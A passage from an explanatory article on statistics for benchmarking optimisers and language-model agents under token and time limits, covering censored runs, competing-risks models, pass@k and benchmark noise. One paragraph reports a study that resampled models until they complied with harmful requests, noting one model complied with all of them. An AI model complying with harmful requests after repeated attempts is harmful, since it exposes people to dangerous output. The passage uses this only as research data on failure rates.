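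The 13 entries reached the target in only 56 of 117 cases, so failures had a large effect on the scores. No entry reached it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in nearly 21 hours, so this task did not affect the ranking. Many of the failures were near misses. AdEMAMix rose from 12th to 2nd with easier targets because it then reached seven instead of three.

A small change in the target can have such a large effect because learning curves flatten. For runs that missed a target, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted the curve

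y(t) = y∞ ± A · t^(−γ),

where y∞ is the level at which the run would eventually settle. Solving this for the target y* gives a time of

t = (A / |y* − y∞|)^(1/γ).

If γ is 0.5, a target half as far from the final level takes four times as long to reach. If the target is beyond the final level, the run never reaches it. The effect of the same 10% also varies by task. The baseline algorithm reached the easier target in about 5% of its original time when predicting clicks on advertisements, but in 75% on a language-modelling task.

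The second-place entry was named after AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past steps to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrants spread the phase-in over 500,000 steps, but most of the tasks run for roughly 8,000 to 113,000, so the average had almost no effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as a well-tuned AdamW. The version that used the slow average properly came 12th.

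Software also affected the results. Schedule-Free AdamW v2 came first in the PyTorch framework and fifth in JAX. On one speech-recognition task, the PyTorch version took about a quarter as long per step as the JAX version, and only the PyTorch version reached the target. On a second image classifier, the PyTorch version took about 1.7 times as long per step, and only the JAX version reached the target. The ranking therefore compares programs, including their frameworks, and not only algorithms.

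Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms, and scored each setting by the time budget divided by the time to target, averaged over the tasks. With the best setting for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, scored 1.51. With a single setting for all nine tasks, NAdamW was slightly ahead, with 0.99 to Muon's 0.93. Muon is therefore the better choice only for someone who can tune the settings for each task.

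In the same experiment, only 1% of the settings of an algorithm called DiLoCo did badly, compared with about 70% for Muon and NAdamW. This doesn't show that DiLoCo is easier to tune, because the researchers searched a much narrower range of learning rates for it. The highest was about three times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 1,000 times for Muon.

### The NanoGPT speed-run

The NanoGPT speed-run, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model on eight graphics processors. Contestants train the model until its validation loss, a measure of prediction error, reaches 3.28. The record time fell from 45 minutes to under three within about a year.

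The contest handles luck differently from MLPerf. Entrants usually fix the length of training in advance, so the time hardly varies and the final loss varies instead. A single run below 3.28 isn't enough. Under the contest's rules, entrants must publish enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their mean loss is at most 3.28. The usual check is a one-sided t-test,

t = (3.28 − x̄) / (s/√n),

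where x̄ is the mean loss of the n runs and s is their standard deviation. If a method averages 3.278 with a standard deviation of 0.002, nine runs are enough. If it averages 3.279, about 25 are necessary, so an entrant may prefer to train slightly longer and give up a little time. Changes that only make the code run faster, without altering the training method, are exempt from the test.

Because the test uses the loss at the end of every run, no run can stop early at a lucky measurement. An entrant could still add runs until p drops below 0.01, so the rule is safest if n is fixed in advance. The test measures only the quality of the model, not how much faster the new method is. Hundreds of experiments may have used the same validation set, so part of the progress may be specific to it.

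Kasimbeg and colleagues object that entrants can change the model and the training algorithm together, so a record doesn't show which change helped. They also warn that such short runs may be a poor guide to longer ones. Learning curves can cross, as the runtime curves of two solvers can. They cite a benchmark of language-model training by Wen and colleagues in which Muon did well on shorter runs but two other algorithms, SOAP and Kron, overtook it on longer ones.

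### Seeds in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually compare rewards after a fixed number of steps, just as the speed-run compares losses after a fixed training time. The program's choices determine the data it learns from, so early luck can affect the whole run.

Henderson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* how misleading a comparison based on a few runs can be. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they looked like the results of different algorithms. At the time, many papers reported five runs or fewer. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a gap can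 occur, but not how often.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to imitate the few runs in a typical paper. The summary scores varied so much between samples that chance could explain some published rankings.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting intervals instead of single figures, using a *stratified bootstrap*, which redraws the runs separately within each game. This measures the uncertainty due to the seeds, with the set of games held fixed. The paper also recommends the *interquartile mean*, which pools all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It is steadier than the median and less sensitive to a few extreme scores than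 the mean. But a program that fails completely on a fifth of the games can have the same interquartile mean as one that does poorly on them, so a user who needs every task to work should look at the full distribution of scores.

A similar problem has since appeared in automated research, where language models propose ideas for improving a program, write the code and keep whatever scores best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to implement the same ideas many times, on tasks that involve sorting table rows into categories. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three training seeds, but different programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point.

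Choosing the best-scoring program made its idea look better than it was. In one of two setups, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.80 points on new test data, while fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.35. In the other, the figures were 0.48 and 0.10. A few tasks account for much of these gaps, and the tests covered only small prediction problems and one family of models.

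The earlier formula for splitting a budget between instances and runs also applies here, with programs as the instances and seeds as the runs. At the costs Ning and colleagues measured, one seed per program was the best design. Two seeds would have been better only if writing a program cost roughly 10 to 13 times as much as running a seed.

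## Language-model agents under token and time limits

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, so that it can, for example, run a command and read the output before continuing. Because of the random draws, two attempts at the same task can differ in length and result. Experimenters usually stop an attempt after a set number of tokens or hours, much like the cutoff for a SAT solver.

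### When a model is a Las Vegas algorithm

A language model becomes part of a Las Vegas algorithm when a checker accepts only its correct answers. For example, a user who wants a proof in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can verify, can run the model repeatedly until the Lean checker accepts one. The returned proof is always valid, but the time to get it is random. If an attempt uses m tokens on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of tokens per proof is m/p, which is the ERT measured in tokens.

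Software tests are weaker checkers, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests and a faulty test can reject a correct program. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired these tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed. Of the tokens used in attempts at the repaired tasks that had failed under the old version, 28.8% had gone into work that proved solvable in the new version.

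In many benchmarks and most everyday use, no checker is available during the attempt. The agent submits one answer, which a grader may mark afterwards. An attempt can then end with a right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer by the cutoff.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) models these three endings with a method called CRATER. Ten models each answered 2,787 mathematics competition problems from the MATH collection ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

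One problem asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, the model Qwen3-8B gave this answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made a division error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing the prime 43 when it reached the limit.

Let F₁(t) be the probability that an attempt has finished with a right answer by token t, F₂(t) the probability that it has finished with a wrong one, and S(t) the probability that it is still going. These three always add up to 1. CRATER estimates two *hazards*. The hazard h₁(t) is the rate at which attempts that are still going at t finish with a right answer, and h₂(t) is the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. The probabilities follow from the hazards:

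S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du),

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) · h₁(u) du, and F₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) · h₂(u) du.

An attempt lasts until u with probability S(u), and one that has lasted until u finishes correctly at the rate h₁(u). Statisticians call this a *competing-risks* model because whichever of the two events happens first rules out the other.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator can't replace it, because treating wrong answers as censored runs would make the estimated share of right answers too high. In the same way, treating memory crashes as censored runs made a solver that failed half the time look certain to finish.

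In CRATER the hazards depend on the model, the number of tokens so far, and ten numbers that summarise the text of the question. Jiang and colleagues fitted the hazards on 1,400 questions and tested them on the other 1,387. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.0910, compared with 0.0996 for a version that ignored both the question and the number of tokens, a modest improvement of about 9%.

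### Accuracy among finished answers

Many reports give the share of right answers among the attempts that finished,

A(t) = F₁(t) / (F₁(t) + F₂(t)).

Measuring an agent's accuracy only on the attempts it finishes within the limit repeats the mistake of averaging only a solver's finished runs. Suppose model X finishes 30 of 100 attempts within the budget and gets 28 right, while model Y finishes 95 and gets 80 right. Accuracy among finished attempts is 93% for X and 84% for Y, but Y gives almost three times as many right answers.

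In the MATH data, the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, whereas Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and one of the Gemma 4 models mostly failed by running out of tokens. Accuracy among finished answers counts only the wrong answers as failures.

This accuracy can also fall as the budget rises. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and for Gemma4-31B, the hazard of a wrong answer eventually exceeds that of a right one. Most attempts that finish after that are wrong, which lowers A(t) even though the number of right answers keeps growing. A user who picked the budget with the highest A(t) would stop some attempts that would have succeeded with a larger budget.

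### Choosing a model and a budget

Jiang and colleagues use CRATER to choose a model and a token limit for each question before any model starts on it. The expected number of tokens under a limit B is the area under S(t) up to B, in other words the restricted mean. If a model costs c per token, the router picks the model and limit with the highest value of

F₁(B) − η · c · E[min(T, B)],

where T is the number of tokens that the attempt would need without a limit and η sets how much weight the cost gets. It chooses among 80 options, the ten models with eight limits each. For comparison, Gemma4-31B, the model with the highest success rate on the training questions, answered every question with the full 4,096 tokens.

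| Method | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B for every question | 97.30% | 2.38% | 0.32% | 36,878 |
| Fixed random mix that ignores the question | 96.42% | 2.58% | 1.00% | 29,362 |
| Results on the most similar training questions | 96.41% | 2.12% | 1.47% | 20,669 |
| CRATER | 96.42% | 2.46% | 1.12% | 17,190 |

CRATER lowers the cost by 53%, but not all of this saving comes from predicting the outcomes of individual questions. The random mix, which uses no predictions about the question, saves 20%, and a simple lookup of similar questions saves 44%.

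The router also gives about nine fewer right answers per 1,000 questions, but it saves 19,688 units per question. It therefore saves about 2.2 million units for each right answer lost, which is 60 times what asking Gemma4-31B once uses. The router is the better choice for anyone who values a right answer at less than 2.2 million units.

Jiang and colleagues used hypothetical prices, setting each from the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 based on its success rate. This makes Gemma4-31B almost three times as expensive per token as any other model, and the saving shrinks when the prices no longer reflect size. Most of the chosen options also kept the full 4,096-token budget, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing models than for choosing budgets.

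### Costs that leave out the failures

Reports of the resources agents use have the same fault if they average over successful attempts alone. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has a milder form of the problem. It uses nearly 35,000 runs on coding tasks to study ways of shortening an agent's record of its earlier work, which otherwise grows with every step. Its success rates include all runs, but its comparisons of token counts, times and costs include only completed runs. It compares each method with an agent whose record is not shortened, on the same tasks. This prevents a method from looking efficient because it completed only the easy tasks, but the comparisons still omit the runs that never completed.

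Satish and colleagues also found that token counts can be a poor measure of running time. With one model on Terminal-Bench, methods that used about a third as many tokens as the unshortened agent could take 20 to 80% longer to run.

Failures matter more the longer they last, and agents' failures last long. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, included a test of two unnamed models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from the Cybench and InterCode benchmarks. Failed attempts typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, and averaged 133 messages compared with 28. An agent with these averages that solves one puzzle in ten sends 28 + 9 · 133 = 1,225 messages per solved puzzle, about 44 times the average for successful attempts.

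### Simulating smaller budgets from logs

The testers ran the models with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, then used the logs to estimate how well the models would have done with lower limits. For each simulated limit, from 10,000 tokens upwards, they counted an attempt as a success if it had originally succeeded within that many tokens. The resulting curve is the runtime distribution, with tokens in place of seconds.

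Model E reached the token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but a higher limit would probably not have prevented most of these failures. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly improved the success rate, and both models' success curves flattened before 1 million. Like solver A, Model E either succeeds early or keeps going without success. In 28.9% of its attempts, it made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in a row. Model F reached the limit on only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, because it usually gave up long before reaching it.

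The testers conclude that the token limit did not cause the failures. The evidence supports this for Model E with limits of up to 5 million tokens. There were no data for Model F on Cybench with the higher limit, and the runs don't show what Model E would have done with 50 million tokens.

The simulated curve is also flawed above 2.5 million tokens. The testers pooled the runs from both experiments and counted attempts that stopped at 2.5 million as failures at every higher limit, although their outcomes there are unknown. This makes the curve too flat. The Kaplan–Meier estimator would avoid the error because it accounts for runs with different cutoffs. The direct comparison of the two experiments does not depend on the pooling, and it also shows almost no gain.

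### Why a shorter log is not a smaller budget

Cutting an agent's log at 500,000 tokens shows what the agent had achieved by then under a larger limit. This equals its performance under a 500,000-token limit only if the limit does not affect how the agent works. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption for their simulated budgets. It is plausible in their case because a model that writes a single answer gets no information about the limit.

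Cutting the log of a long run to simulate a smaller budget fails for an agent that receives its limit in the instructions or can look it up. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of 2.6 to 5.6 million similar questions, such as whether a product matches a shopper's search, with a budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours. That is at most about two tokens per question, so an agent has to build something that uses fewer tokens, such as a small program, and apply it to all the questions. The agents can check their remaining tokens at any time. If an experimenter cut such a log at 2.5 million tokens, the agent might still be building the program and would score no better than an uninformative guess. An agent with a budget of 2.5 million could have built a simpler program and finished. The simulated curve is then too low at small budgets. It would be too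 high if a tight limit made agents rush and submit poor work.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of announcing a limit separately from the effect of enforcing it. In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B repaired faulty Python functions. After each attempt it learned how many hidden tests its program had passed, and it could try again up to ten times. The limit of 1,532 tokens allowed about two tries. Each row of the table covers 544 runs, from 136 tasks with four seeds each. The "unrelated sentence" told the model that its task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

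| Limit | Added sentence | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| None | states the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| 1,532 tokens | none | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| 1,532 tokens | unrelated | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| 1,532 tokens | states the budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Announcing the enforced limit did 2.8 percentage points worse than the unrelated sentence (95% interval from 6.2 worse to 0.7 better). When the limit allowed only a single try, it did 4.2 points worse. If Nabi and colleagues had compared the announcement only with adding no sentence, they would have credited it with a gain of 4.4 points. Adding any sentence seems to have an effect in this experiment, though they tested only one unrelated sentence, and its mention of evaluation may have mattered.

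The result suggests that cutting logs is a fair approximation for short repairs by a model like this one. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, because a limit of one to four tries leaves little to plan. Even so, such agents may not make good use of information about their limit. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, a range for the budget they still needed. Agents that were better at the tasks were not much better at these predictions (the correlation was about 0.35).

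In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, the limit cut the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and the tokens per solved task by a factor of almost twelve. Without it, runs stopped only at a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which 136 of the 544 runs reached. Since only about 144 runs failed, nearly every failure reached the ceiling, and these runs account for most of the tokens. The limit saves about 9,460 tokens and loses 0.2 solved tasks per run, so it is worthwhile if a solved task is worth less than about 47,000 tokens.

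Looser limits reduce the success rate less. On a smaller set of 18 repair tasks, the model solved 63.0% with a limit of one try, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. A weaker model, Qwen3-4B, solved 11.1% without a limit and none in 108 runs with a limit.

### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Three statistics describe repeated attempts at the same task. If the task's success probability is p, then *pass@1* = p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* = pᵏ is the probability that all k succeed.

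The probability p is unknown, so experimenters estimate these figures from m recorded attempts of which c succeeded. They work out how often k attempts, picked at random from the m, would include at least one success, or only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 5 successes in 10 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 10/45, or 78%. Putting p = 0.5 into the first formula would give 75%, which is slightly too low on average because c/m is itself a noisy estimate.

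An agent's pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 can be far apart. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. DeepSWE-preview, running in one of two agent programs, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger model running in the other program, had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

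The figure a user needs depends on whether they have a reliable checker. With one, the user can make up to five attempts and keep one that passes, so the success rate is pass@5, and the tokens and time are the totals for all the attempts made. Without one, the user can't tell which of the five answers is right. Someone who lets an agent handle the same kind of request every day without supervision needs pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 repeats the best-of-N fault.

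Repeated attempts are not always the best use of a token budget, even with a checker. In the MATH data, averaged over the ten models, ten attempts of up to 512 tokens gave at least one right answer in 51.4% of cases. Five attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, which use no more tokens in the worst case, did so in 81.2%. A single attempt of up to 4,096 tokens succeeded about 88% of the time on the training questions. A written solution needs some minimum length, so short attempts waste tokens here, just as frequent restarts waste time for solver B.

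### Why failures fall as a power law

If all 500 tasks had the same success probability of 34.4%, DeepSWE-preview would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The measured values, 52.9% and 15.5%, are much closer together because the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

The same mixture explains why failures fall far more slowly with repeated attempts across a benchmark than on a single task. On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Researchers found that the average over a whole benchmark fell only as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest tasks.

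Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the tasks, so that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is, on average,

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

For large k, the factor (1 − p)ᵏ is close to zero unless p is small, and for small p it is close to e^(−pk). Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. If f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b > 0, the share becomes

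∫₀^∞ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−pk) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. This is a power law with exponent b. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks only as k^(−b).

For example, if the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. With b = 0.5, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts. The pooled runtimes of a solver on many instances have a heavy tail for the same reason.

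Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, if the failures fall as a power law, the density must have this shape near zero.

They checked the explanation on existing data from repeated attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 MATH problems, and from repeated attempts to get models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem and request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems or requests followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no request had a tiny success probability, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

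The result lets an experimenter estimate b from the distribution of success rates rather than from the failures after thousands of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error by about a factor of ten. The forecast still depends on tasks whose success rate is too low to measure. If an agent can never solve a fifth of the tasks, its pass@k levels off at 80%, and a modest number of attempts can't distinguish those tasks from ones with a success probability of one in a million.

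Ignoring such differences between tasks badly inflates forecasts. For ten attempts of up to 512 tokens each, Jiang and colleagues first put CRATER's predicted p for each question into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ and averaged the results. This gave a forecast of 90.1%, but the measured rate was 51.4%. After they corrected the average prediction and allowed p to vary around it, the forecast was 52.1%.

### Predicting the time to success

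Before starting an agent, a user may want to know how many steps it could need. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, predict an upper limit on the number of steps for each task as it arrives, aiming for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%, to succeed within their limits. The method raises later limits if too many tasks exceed theirs, and lowers them if too few do. An external checker decides when a task has succeeded.

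Users stop some runs early, and letting all of them continue would be too expensive. Counting every stopped run as having exceeded its limit would make the limits far too high, while ignoring the stopped runs would make them too low.

Lotan and colleagues' method, PROBE, continues only a random selection of runs in a separate environment. If it follows each run up to its limit with probability 1/4, it counts every observed run that exceeds the limit as four, because on average three similar runs go unobserved for each one observed. This count is unbiased but varies a lot, so PROBE also uses a model's estimate of the chance that each run exceeds its limit. Using the estimate adds no bias even if it is poor, and a good estimate makes the count much steadier.

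The method chooses at random which runs to continue, so the reason for stopping can't distort the result the way it does when an experimenter stops runs that look hopeless. In tests on software engineering, answering questions from retrieved documents and following instructions, PROBE's limits were tighter than those of a simpler weighting method, and the share of tasks that met them was closer to the target. The guarantee holds only on average over all tasks, so hard tasks may exceed their limits more often than easy ones. If more than 10% of the tasks are impossible for the agent, no finite limits can cover 90% of all tasks.

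### Scores that change from run to run

Benchmark tables usually give one score per agent, from a single attempt at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two agent programs at two settings of the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the twelve combinations, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst scores of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

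Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token, did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware groups calculations, can change a token. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A 3-point lead between two single runs could therefore easily be due to chance, and a lead has to exceed about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs of each agent, a 1.3-point lead in average score is enough. These thresholds apply to the benchmark's 500 tasks, and a claim about other tasks also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

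The noise varies from task to task. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's evaluation five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In the joint testing exercise, Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles and Model F on 45. Extra attempts are most informative on tasks with mixed results.

The noise does not hide large differences between agents. In three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on optimising programs, the standard deviation of an agent's score was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last of the eight in every round, and only agents with similar scores swapped places.

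### How the machine affects the score

The results of an agent that runs programs also depend on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processor power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. The gap between top agents in published rankings is often smaller than that.

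The strict setting gave each task exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends and killed any task that exceeded them, even briefly. This caused 5.8% of tasks to fail for technical reasons. Tripling the resources cut such failures to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that helped the agent solve more tasks, raising the success rate by almost 4 points while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages, which exceeded the strict memory limit. Others wrote the mathematical code themselves and needed far less memory.

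A strict limit favours economical agents, and a generous one favours agents that use large tools. Either choice is valid, but a score is incomplete without the resource settings. Anthropic recommends stating both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the task, and being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are documented and equal. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

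Time limits have a similar effect, since a slow connection to the model uses up part of the allowance. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day but did not measure this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method, trying the tasks with ample resources and setting limits that don't affect the results. It gave every task 8 hours, and the leading models now rarely run out of time. This makes success rates easier to compare but less informative about efficiency. For example, on the full set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

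### Timing human experts

Some studies measure an agent's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. The evaluation group METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times human experts took in successful attempts.

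Some human attempts also end in failure or at a time limit, and averaging only the successful times leaves these out. Suppose ten experts try a task with a limit of 8 hours. Six succeed, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and four are still working at the limit. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.6 hours. The median for all ten is 5 hours, which can be calculated without knowing how long the other four would have taken.

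The error makes the models look less capable, because a task that takes a typical expert 5 hours is counted as a 2.6-hour task. It is probably largest for long tasks, which more people fail. The remedy, as for solvers, is to report the share of experts who finished and, if more than half did, to use the median time of all the experts, including those who did not finish. If fewer than half finished, the study can only show that the median is longer than the time limit.

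As with crashed solver runs, a study should record why an expert stopped. An expert who leaves after an hour because the pay is too low counts as a censored run, while one who leaves because the task is too hard should count as never finishing.
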